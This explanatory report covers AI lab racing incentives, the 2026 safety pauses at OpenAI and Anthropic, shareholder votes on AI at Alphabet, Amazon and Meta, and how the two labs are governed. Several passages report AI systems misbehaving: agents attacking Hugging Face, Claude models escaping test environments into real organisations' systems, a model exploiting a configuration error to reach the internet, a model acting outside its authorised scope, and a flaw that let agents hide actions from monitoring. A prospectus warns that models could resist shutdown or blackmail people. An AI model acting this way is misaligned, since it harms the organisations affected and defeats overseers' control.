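In Gan's model, two forces make the labs race. Each lab wants to beat the others to the prize, and each counts only its own share of the harm its speed might cause. Gan measures how much each force matters by removing it from the model. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, removing the contest for the prize first closes over 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule. If that chance is 25%, it closes 69%. The contest accounts for less of the gap if Gan removes the other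 force first. Its average share over both orders is 65% at the higher chance of catastrophe and 44% at the lower.

The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and aren't forecasts. Gan assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into research, then calculates how strongly they must want to win for this to make sense. Gan also leaves customer payments out of the labs' payoff, so the model can't be used to test whether a reputation for safety would slow the labs down.

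Gan finds that if only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way. But if every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs keep secrets, and anything they published would also reach foreign rivals.

### The race to the top

Dario Amodei's alternative is a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he describes Anthropic's strategy as showing that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies compete on safety. The idea is that customers prefer the safer product, other companies copy its safeguards to win them back, and the whole industry improves. In the invented game, this would mean that customers pay a careful firm an extra 3, so both firms would choose to be careful and earn 40 each.

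Other companies have copied some of Anthropic's safety practices. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a plan for handling increasingly dangerous models, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar plans within eight months. Rivalry was only part of the reason, because the British government also asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before a summit that November.

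A race to the top also needs customers who can tell whether a rival has copied the substance of a safeguard or just its name. It works best for safeguards that take little time, because encouraging a rival to publish a policy is much easier than encouraging it to delay its best model for a year.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic originally promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause the training or release of new models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. It dropped that promise in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on. By the company's own account, competition led it to weaken its commitment, as the race models predict.

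Kaplan's reason is overstated, at least in those models. In the invented game, a firm that stays careful while its rival goes fast cuts the risk from 10% to 6%. This helps everybody else a good deal but lowers the firm's own payoff from −15 to −17.2. Gan also finds that one lab's restraint does some good. Kaplan could accurately say that if Anthropic stopped alone, it would help other people less than it had hoped and would lose its position.

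On the same day, the Pentagon gave Anthropic its ultimatum over safeguards on Claude. The company was willing to risk a large contract to keep those safeguards, but would no longer promise to stop training while others continued. The two decisions are consistent if Anthropic can bear losing one customer more easily than losing its place among the leading companies.

### The pauses of August and September

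OpenAI did slow down that summer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI acted after its agents attacked Hugging Face and early tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyberattack capability in its safety framework.

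OpenAI reported that the pause brought significant costs and delays to its research. Its new monitoring also added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. The company said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. As that title suggests, Meta did not slow down too.

OpenAI paused in response to an incident. Pressure from customers seems to have played little part, since ChatGPT kept growing after the attack, and competition from rivals was a reason not to pause. The pause fits Fudenberg and Koh's model better than it fits a simple race, because a leading company stopped for a time when it saw that the danger was greater than it had thought. But OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and began releasing Astra six days later.

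Anthropic had incidents of its own. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how Claude models got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into real organisations' systems. In a post on 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. An incident was again the most likely cause of these steps, which came only six months after the company had dropped its promise to pause.

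On 20 September, another OpenAI model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that during those 11 days the company had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its restricted systems. They found several, including previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and OpenAI fixed them.

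Outsiders could not fully confirm that the problems were gone. In an earlier review, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

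OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal. The expected reaction of customers may also have influenced the decision, since a business that lets an AI agent work on its files doesn't want it to do things that nobody authorised. Shelving the model could therefore be an example of market discipline working before a sale, and a clearer one than any of the other pauses.

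OpenAI gave the length of two of its training pauses, and each lasted two weeks or less. They gave the company time to repair particular systems, but they were far shorter than the slowdown that Gan's common rule would require. OpenAI could pause briefly without an agreement with its rivals, but it might not have been able to pause for long without one.

### Amodei calls for a slower pace

On 12 September, Amodei argued in his essay that companies should improve their models more slowly. He wrote that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom, and that investing in safety was no longer enough. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* gives his two reasons as AI's growing ability to develop more advanced AI and an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. So a rival's accident helped persuade him. Some of his researchers had publicly warned about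 the danger a few days earlier.

He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access to check their safety practices, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would seek wider agreements, including with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives are dangerous but objects to letting Amodei decide what to do about them. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company has a selfish reason to like a slowdown that keeps it ahead. The slowdown could still be a good idea, since both firms in the invented game gain by being careful together, but the leader's self-interest is a good reason to let somebody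 else write the rules.

Sam Altman quickly agreed and promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators the same access as its employees. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Still, Altman's pledge is the clearest example of a race to the top in 2026, because one company adopted a safety practice and its main competitor promised to match it. The competitor's move influenced OpenAI, although the attack on Hugging Face had already put OpenAI under pressure to give outsiders access.

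Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a proposed slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. On 29 September six leading AI and chip companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each company can still develop as fast as it likes.

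### What happened to the evaluator pledges

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide reports that the two companies already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic would pay for the evaluation. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business at an AI company should do this work.

METR has fewer such ties. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its findings. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* adds that six METR employees get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk team, excluding users' data, legal matters and the design of the models. Anthropic can ask METR to remove information in certain categories but can't prevent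 publication.

OpenAI took longer, signing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. They get some of the internal resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, and it will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

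Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. They cover selected questions for a limited period, and Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. METR will choose its own priorities, but only within one large training run.

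Employees may also hesitate to talk to the evaluators. OpenAI had fired three people that autumn, and two of them said they believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a copy of a CNBC report, says OpenAI disputes this and accuses them of breaking its rules on sensitive information.

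So OpenAI copied Anthropic's practice, but so far in a weaker form. The race to the top does little to prevent this, because few customers will compare the two companies' agreements with METR. Both companies can say that independent experts are checking their models. If customers notice only that claim, the company with the stricter arrangement bears the extra cost and delay without gaining sales.

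In November, Amodei turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which sets out principles for an AI law and lists what Anthropic already does voluntarily. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the principles include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit to stop AI from completely taking over its own improvement.

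Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that companies can have selfish reasons to ask for rules like these, because a rule that binds everyone removes the pressure to cut safety to keep up. In the invented game, a law that made both firms careful would raise each firm's expected payoff from −15 to 37. A company could therefore sincerely want such a law and still go as fast as it can until it passes.

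## What have shareholders asked of listed AI companies, and how did the votes go?

A company's owners can press it to be more careful without waiting for a law or for its rivals to slow down. At Alphabet (which owns Google), Amazon and Meta, even a small shareholder can ask all the others to vote on a request to the board, known as a shareholder proposal. In 2026, shareholders at these companies voted on at least ten proposals related to AI. All failed, and hardly any concerned the safety of an AI product. OpenAI and Anthropic had only private investors in spring 2026, so they held no public votes of this kind.

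### How a proposal reaches the ballot

The SEC's *Rule 14a-8* sets the conditions for getting a proposal onto the ballot. The SEC, or Securities and Exchange Commission, regulates American stock markets. A shareholder qualifies by holding $2,000 of voting shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. Amazon is worth about $2.8 trillion, so someone who owns a tiny fraction of it can put a question to everyone else. The process has four steps:

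1. The shareholder sends the company a proposal of up to 500 words.
2. The company can accept it, negotiate a deal in which the shareholder withdraws it, or try to exclude it. It may exclude a proposal that concerns ordinary business decisions, for example, or asks for something the company has already done.
3. If the proposal survives, the company prints it in its proxy statement, the document it sends to shareholders before the annual meeting. The board usually adds its reasons for opposing it.
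4. Shareholders vote, mostly in advance, by authorising somebody else (a proxy) to cast their votes at the meeting.

Even a proposal that wins a majority rarely binds the board. State law generally makes directors responsible for running the company, so shareholders usually word their proposals as requests. If a board ignores a majority vote, investors might vote against its directors at the next election, but this is a weak threat at a company whose founders hold most of the votes.

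### What changed in 2026

A company that wanted to exclude a proposal used to ask the SEC's staff to confirm that it could. In November 2025 the staff said they would stop answering almost all such requests for the 2026 season, citing a shortage of resources after a government shutdown. Companies still had to notify the SEC, but they could decide for themselves whether to exclude a proposal, and a shareholder who disagreed could go to court.

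Shareholders submitted about 789 proposals for the 2026 season, down from 951 in 2025, according to *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026). *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (Westcott, 2026) counts 714, down from 898. The SEC's withdrawal was probably not the main reason for the drop. Environmental and social proposals fell by 32%, which the activist group As You Sow blames on earlier SEC guidance and growing political division. Companies excluded 22% of proposals, about the same as the 24% they excluded the year before.

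Amazon was an exception. In 2025 it tried to exclude twelve proposals, but the SEC's staff agreed about only five, and four of the others reached the ballot. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and shareholders voted on none of them. One of the seven, about responsible AI, was probably the closest to AI safety of that year's proposals at Amazon.

Some investors responded by urging others to vote against the directors they held responsible. In their appeal, *Amazon Vote on Directors (Patricia Stonesifer)*, published by PRI (2026), they accused the board of failing to engage with the people who had filed proposals. The directors still won, apparently with 90% to 94% of the vote.

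### What the AI proposals were about

Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Glass Lewis is a proxy adviser, a firm that recommends how investors should vote. Its averages leave out Apple and Microsoft, which hold their meetings at other times of the year.

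The ten results below also average 7.6%, so they probably cover the proposals Glass Lewis counted in 2026. The Alphabet figures come partly from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's official vote totals.

| Subject | Company | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of data centres on climate goals | Amazon | 18.4% |
| Effect of data centres on climate goals | Alphabet | 7.4% |
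| Effect of data centres on climate goals | Meta | 6.9% |
| Water use in developing AI | Alphabet | 1.5% |
| Data used to develop and train AI | Alphabet | 12.3% |
| Data used to develop and train AI | Meta | 10.2% |
| Privacy of users' and customers' data | Alphabet | 6.0% |
| AI-generated misinformation | Alphabet | 9.3% |
| Making the audit committee responsible for AI oversight | Alphabet | 3.7% |
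| An advisory council of workers on AI | Amazon | 0.001% |

Four of the ten proposals were about energy, climate or water, and three were about data. The misinformation proposal came closest to addressing whether an AI product harms people. None of the ten was specifically about testing models for dangerous capabilities, keeping AI agents under control or slowing the development of more powerful systems. The audit committee proposal was about which directors should oversee AI, not what limits they should set, though the committee might have looked into such questions.

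One likely reason is that most people who file proposals came to AI from other causes. At Alphabet, these filers included religious investors, a union-backed investment group and conservative campaigners. A group that has spent years on climate change will naturally ask about a data centre's electricity use before it asks whether a model could help someone attack a hospital.

AI proposals covered somewhat broader subjects across the whole American market. Zepralka and colleagues count 20 in 2026, up from 18 in 2025 and 12 in 2024, including some on military uses or job losses. None that had come to a vote won a majority. Median support was about 10%, and the highest was 26%.

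Meta's shareholders also voted on a child safety proposal, which the table leaves out because it wasn't specifically about AI. It received no more than about 7% of the vote, according to preliminary results reported by Barchart (2026). The vote came less than a year after Reuters published details of the company's guidelines for chatbots talking to children. That August, Meta agreed to broader changes for minors, which went well beyond anything its shareholders had been willing to request.

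### The odd result at Amazon

Barchart's *Amazon.com shareholders back board as Jassy touts AI, AWS growth* (2026) reports that Joan Morris, who works in an Amazon warehouse in Georgia, proposed the advisory council from the floor of the meeting, which may explain why it received only 0.001% support. She wanted a council made up mostly of hourly and frontline workers because she thought employees needed to know more about how the company was using AI and robots.

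Boardroom Alpha's *Amazon Com Inc* (2026) lists four shareholder proposals on the printed ballot, and her proposal is not among them. Most shareholders vote before the meeting, so few of them had a chance to support it. Companies can often use the proxies they have collected to vote against proposals that are not on the ballot. The result therefore provides almost no evidence of what investors thought of her idea, and Westcott leaves it out of her list of votes.

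Without this proposal, average support in 2026 would have been about 8.4%, so the proposal accounts for more than a third of the fall from 9.8%.

Support for proposals repeated from the year before hardly changed. The one on AI data went from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet and from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta, while Amazon's climate proposal fell from 20.1% to 18.4%. Most of the fall in support in 2026 seems to come from unpopular new proposals rather than from shareholders changing their minds about old ones.

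The much larger fall between 2024 and 2025 came as the biggest proxy adviser, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), went from backing 43% of environmental and social proposals overall to backing 10%. The proposals also changed, so this shift may not explain the whole drop.

### Did the founders defeat the proposals?

Alphabet and Meta have dual-class shares, meaning some shares carry more votes than others, and the founders hold shares with ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg controlled 60.8% of the votes at Meta in 2026, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin controlled 52.9% at Alphabet. The founders owned less than 20% of the economic value of each company, but they could defeat any proposal even if every other shareholder supported it.

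To find out whether other shareholders wanted the proposals, we can take the founders' votes out. Neither company publishes its results by type of share, so this requires an assumption, which is that the founders used all their votes and opposed every proposal. They very probably did, since both boards recommended voting against them. Support among outsiders is then

**S ÷ (1 − F ÷ T)**

S is the proposal's share of the votes cast, F is the founders' share of all existing votes, and T is the share of all existing votes that shareholders cast.

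Meta's founder held 60.8% of all votes. About 92% of votes were present, so the founder cast about 66% of them (60.8 ÷ 92) and outsiders cast the other 34%. The proposal on AI data got 10.2% of the votes cast, or roughly three in ten outside votes (10.2 ÷ 34).

Alphabet counted 91.3% of votes as present, but that includes shares held through brokers who could vote only on the choice of auditor because their clients had given no instructions. About 87.2% of votes counted on the shareholder proposals. Outsiders cast 39% of those, and about 31% of their votes supported the proposal on AI data. Using the 91.3% turnout would give about 29%. Meta's turnout may include similar votes, in which case the 30% figure for outsiders' support there is slightly too low.

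| Proposal | All votes | Outsiders' votes (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per share, Alphabet | 31.2% | 79% |
| One vote per share, Meta | 26.5% | 78% |
| AI data, Alphabet | 12.3% | 31% |
| AI data, Meta | 10.2% | 30% |
| AI misinformation, Alphabet | 9.3% | 24% |
| Child safety, Meta | No more than about 7% | No more than about 21% |
| Audit committee and AI, Alphabet | 3.7% | 9% |

Nearly four-fifths of outside votes supported the proposals to give every share one vote, but the founders' votes defeated them. The AI proposals would have failed even without the founders' votes. To win half of the outside votes, a proposal needed about 17% of the total vote at Meta or 20% at Alphabet, and no AI proposal got that much.

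Outsiders' support at Alphabet is still well short of half if we define outsiders more narrowly. Some of the company's ten-vote shares belong to people other than Page and Brin. If we exclude those shares too, and assume they all voted against the proposal on AI data, support rises to 37.6%. At Amazon, where no founder has shares with extra votes, the most popular AI proposal got 18.4%.

Founder control may still make it harder for a proposal to come back. Rule 14a-8 lets a company exclude a subject that shareholders have voted on twice in five years if it got less than 15% the last time. The founders' votes count towards that percentage, so a proposal at Meta needs about 44% of the outside votes to reach 15%. Alphabet could exclude the proposal on AI data in 2027, although *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* expects it to qualify. Shareholders have now voted on it twice, and it got only 12.3%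 the last time, even though 31% of outside votes were in favour.

### Why outside shareholders vote no

Much of the outside vote belongs to firms that run index funds, which buy shares in every company on a list rather than choosing among them. Vanguard, State Street and BlackRock together manage about 15% of Amazon's shares. Raimonde (2026), in *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals*, reports that all three have reduced their support for environmental and social measures. Amazon's climate proposal would almost certainly have fallen short of half the vote even with the support of all three.

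In principle, an index fund should want more safety than a shareholder who owns only the AI company, because the fund often also owns shares in the companies that would be harmed. If an AI company's agents break into a bank, a fund that holds shares in both loses money on the bank. But the fund's losses don't include the harm to people, such as the patients of a hospital that hackers shut down. The firm that manages the fund also gains little from preventing losses, because it earns only a small fee on the money it saves.

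Pressing a company can also create legal obligations for a fund manager. In February 2025 the SEC changed its guidance on when a large investor counts as passive. According to Zepralka and colleagues, managers who press a company too hard may have to file the fuller disclosures required of investors who seek to influence control of a company. As a result, many large investors changed how they talk to companies, and they may have become more cautious about how they vote.

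Investors with shares in thousands of companies can't study every proposal, so many consult proxy advisers such as ISS. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) reports that social proposals averaged 34% support when ISS backed them and 10% when it didn't. ISS may simply back the kinds of proposals that investors already like, so this gap doesn't prove that it changed the results. At Alphabet, too, the proposal on AI data, which ISS supported, did better than those on misinformation and the audit committee, which it opposed. Proxy advisers also face political pressure. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the SEC to review its rules for them.

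Investors may also think that the board is better placed to decide. Alphabet told shareholders that its policies already covered misinformation and the data used to train AI. It opposed the audit committee proposal partly because it had set up a separate committee for risk and compliance in October 2025. An investor who cares a great deal about AI safety could still think that the audit committee, which already met thirteen times in 2025, was the wrong committee to oversee it. Glass Lewis similarly argues that investors are reluctant to override a board unless someone identifies a clear problem and offers a sensible solution.

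Some investors decide how to vote by asking whether a problem could affect the company's finances or is very important in its industry. NBIM, which manages Norway's state fund, cited a test of this kind when it voted against another proposal at Amazon, on how the company vets charities. Harm to outsiders passes a financial test only if it is likely to cost the company money through lawsuits, fines or lost sales. In the rule for the company's decision, an investor using a financial test would count s × p × H + L and leave out the rest of H, as the company does.

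Shareholders also have a lot of money at stake in AI. Alphabet spent $91.4 billion on data centres and other long-term investments in 2025, 74% more than the year before, while its profit rose 32% to $132.2 billion. An investor who expects AI to produce the next decade's profits has good reason to reject anything that might slow it down. But trust in the board, or doubt that another report would be useful, better explains why shareholders rejected a report on misinformation, which would have cost Alphabet almost nothing.

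Some shareholders were more successful in 2026 when they asked for more AI. Westcott describes how the hedge fund Starboard Value pressed TripAdvisor to adopt AI faster to cut costs. The company settled by giving Starboard four of the ten seats on its enlarged board. Another fund, Irenic Capital Management, made a similar demand of Snap, which announced in April that it would lay off 16% of its full-time staff and use more AI. Snap may have planned this anyway. These funds were better placed than most people who file proposals, because they could threaten the directors' jobs and promise other shareholders higher profits.

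### What a low vote can still win

Kelly Poole of As You Sow, who presented the climate proposal at Amazon, told Raimonde that the percentage of votes a proposal wins matters less than showing concern and teaching other investors about the risk. A vote also attracts journalists and gives activists a reason to meet the company. Jill Fisch, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, said that alerting other investors to a risk might affect the share price.

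Voting records also understate what activists achieve, because shareholders may withdraw a proposal before the vote if the company offers them enough. Shareholders withdrew about a quarter of environmental and social proposals in 2026, and some of them got what they wanted. For example, the conservative Heritage Foundation withdrew its proposal at the software company Salesforce after the company agreed to stop using one organisation's list of hate groups to vet charities. Raimonde describes two older shareholder campaigns, which led FedEx to review its severance pay for executives and Netflix to require its directors to stand for election every year.

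None of these concessions concerned AI safety, and there were probably few undisclosed deals over AI proposals. Zepralka and colleagues found that about 90% of AI proposals since 2024 had gone to a vote, compared with roughly 70% of all proposals in 2026. So at most about one AI proposal in ten can have ended in a deal before the vote, and companies excluded some of those from the ballot. Activists might also have won private concessions without filing a proposal, or after losing a vote, but outsiders can't count such cases.

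Alphabet's new risk committee is the best candidate for a concession to shareholders on AI. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* suggests that the audit committee proposal may have led the company to create it before the vote. The evidence is thin, since Alphabet could have created the committee for many other reasons, and it met only once in 2025. Alphabet also responded to the proposal on water by telling shareholders more about its plans for managing water, but this was a small step and unrelated to whether Google's AI is safe.

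Large technology companies may not talk to the people who file proposals. The activist group Open MIC complained in *Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2023) that neither Amazon nor Alphabet had contacted it about any of the proposals it supported that year. A company that expects to win every vote has little reason to negotiate, but a lawsuit can give it one. In 2026 shareholders sued six companies for excluding their proposals, though none of the cases concerned AI. AT&T, PepsiCo and Axon quickly settled. The first two put the proposals on their ballots, and Axon published the information that the shareholder had asked for. A federal court in Massachusetts ordered a fourth company to include a proposal, while another in Washington, D.C., let the other two leave theirs out.

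Shareholders may soon lose their federal right to put proposals on a company's ballot. On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, which grants that right, arguing that it never had the legal authority to make such a rule. Under the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), state law and each company's own rules would decide whether a proposal goes on the ballot. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026) reports that the SEC also objects to the bargaining power that filers get from a guaranteed place on the ballot. That objection supports the activists' claim that proposals can matter even when they lose.

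If the rule goes and nothing replaces it, a shareholder could still make a proposal at the meeting but would generally have to pay to send materials to other shareholders. Under the SEC's plan, the company could also vote the proxies it had collected against the proposal, except those of shareholders who had ticked a box to prevent this. A warehouse worker like Joan Morris probably couldn't afford such a campaign, though a large pension fund might. Without one, her next proposal might do no better than 0.001%.

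## What do investors press for at OpenAI and Anthropic?

Private investors can press a company harder than shareholders who file proposals, because they can set conditions before they hand over money. The best-known conditions at OpenAI were about profit. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and from 2019 it raised money through a subsidiary that capped investors' returns. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion from investors who could reportedly ask for their money back if it didn't change this structure within two years. When the Japanese group SoftBank led a $40 billion funding round in March 2025, it disclosed that the total could shrink to $20 billion unless OpenAI restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI restructured that October and removed the cap.

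These public conditions mentioned neither safety tests nor pauses, though investors may have asked for either in private. OpenAI had also planned to free the business from the nonprofit's control, which investors might have wanted, but it dropped that plan after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

### Who can overrule whom

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company that runs ChatGPT and can remove any of them. Outside investors own most of the shares but can't choose the board. The foundation's safety committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can stop the company from releasing a model.

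The foundation has two weaknesses as an overseer. When the restructuring took effect, nearly all of its directors also sat on the company's board, so they were mostly supervising themselves. OpenAI agreed that within a year at least two of them would sit only on the foundation's board. The foundation also owned about 26% of the company, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion. A pause that cut OpenAI's value by 10% would have cost the foundation $13 billion that it could otherwise have given to charity.

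Anthropic's overseer, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, is a group of trustees with no financial interest in the company, and its special share pays nothing. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that this share elects four of the seven directors. The trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but it can choose a majority of directors who would.

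Anthropic's seven founders hold another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. Each founder who stays at the company has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. So if the founders vote together, they can defeat any shareholder proposal, including one from investors who want Anthropic to be less careful. The founders of Alphabet and Meta can also defeat shareholder proposals.

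The trust may not have the last word either. Mowshowitz concludes from the company's prospectus that the founders can overrule it if the employees side with them. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. The board has a separate safety and risk committee, whose members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*

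### What directors may do, and who could sue

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must weigh shareholders' returns, a stated public purpose and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, states its purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

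Directors of an ordinary company can spend money on safety if they can plausibly argue that it will pay off in the long run. Directors of a public benefit corporation can admit that a measure will cost shareholders money and adopt it anyway. OpenAI's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide questions of safety and security, under the terms Delaware's attorney general published in 2025.

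The legal form permits directors to protect the public, but it doesn't give the public a way to make them do so. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that this form makes directors directly accountable only to shareholders, which is one reason the company created the trust. A hospital that an AI agent attacked could sue over its own losses, but it couldn't sue the directors for giving too little weight to the public purpose.

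Only shareholders can bring that kind of case. In a private company, they must together hold at least 2% of the shares, which would be worth $25 billion at OpenAI's latest valuation of $1.25 trillion. In a listed company, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed at just over $97 on their first day of trading. At that price, about 20,600 shares would be enough. By going public, Anthropic made it possible for a fairly small investor to sue its directors for neglecting safety.

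Such an investor would probably lose. Delaware courts accept a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and chose something that a person of sound judgment could approve. The same rule would protect Anthropic's directors if a shareholder sued them for delaying a profitable model.

State attorneys general could also oppose OpenAI, because they can enforce a charity's purpose. They could go to court if the foundation ignored its mission or OpenAI broke the promises it made in 2025. They don't need to own shares to do this, and they answer to voters, including people who have never used ChatGPT.

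### The removal and return of Sam Altman

The main test of such a board came in November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal control of the company. Investors had no right to choose directors, and OpenAI had advised them to view their investment in the spirit of a donation. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned in protest. Over the weekend, Altman's supporters negotiated for his return, but the board appointed a new interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them there unless the board brought Altman back and resigned. Late on Tuesday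 OpenAI announced a deal for his return. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

Only some of what investors did is on record. Microsoft made its job offer publicly, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said OpenAI's governance had to change. The employees wrote in their letter that Microsoft had promised them all jobs. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that some investors were considering suing the board. Microsoft later received a non-voting seat on the new board and gave it up in 2024.

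It is much harder to tell whether investors forced the board to give in. The employees' threat may have been enough, since an AI company with no researchers is worth very little. But Microsoft's offer made the threat more credible, because the employees could move together to a company with the money and computers to continue their work. They also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because his departure put a planned sale of their shares at risk. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead the purchase at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. It is unclear how many employees signed for the money, out of loyalty or because colleagues were signing.

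The dispute is also an imperfect test of what would happen if a board stopped a dangerous model. OpenAI's new board had the law firm WilmerHale investigate. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, the old board acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts can be true, because a board can't supervise safety if it can't trust what the chief executive tells it about safety, even if no particular product has alarmed it.

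OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but couldn't make anyone work for his replacement. Anthropic's trust would face the same problem if it tried to remove a popular chief executive. If Mowshowitz is right about Anthropic's share structure, employees wouldn't have to threaten to leave, because they and the founders could overrule the trust by voting.

### What Anthropic tells investors

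Anthropic went public in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record. OpenAI had filed confidential paperwork for its own IPO in June, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026), but it later delayed its plans. A confidential filing lets a company get the SEC's comments before the public sees a prospectus.

CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that nearly a third of Anthropic's prospectus is about what could go wrong. Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that models could resist shutdown or blackmail people to stay in operation. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that Anthropic also says its products' effects on mental health are not yet fully understood, and that it might have to withdraw a model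 at significant expense if dangerous abilities appeared after release.

These warnings help protect Anthropic from lawsuits. Investors who lose money can sue if a prospectus left out an important risk, so a company has reason to list every risk its lawyers can think of. A long list is therefore weak evidence of how much the company will do about any of them.

NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic warns investors it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, even if this hurts shareholders in the near term. But by Mowshowitz's reading, the company won't slow AI development on its own, and says it will lose to its rivals unless its models learn to build better models. It also admits that models developed this way could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

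On the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to have confidence that its systems were safe, and that it would "not bend to either business or political pressure". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes his message at length. His promise is compatible with the prospectus if he meant that Anthropic would finish checking each model before releasing it, not that it would slow down while rivals raced ahead. Nine months earlier, the company had dropped its formal promise to pause, which makes this one harder to believe.

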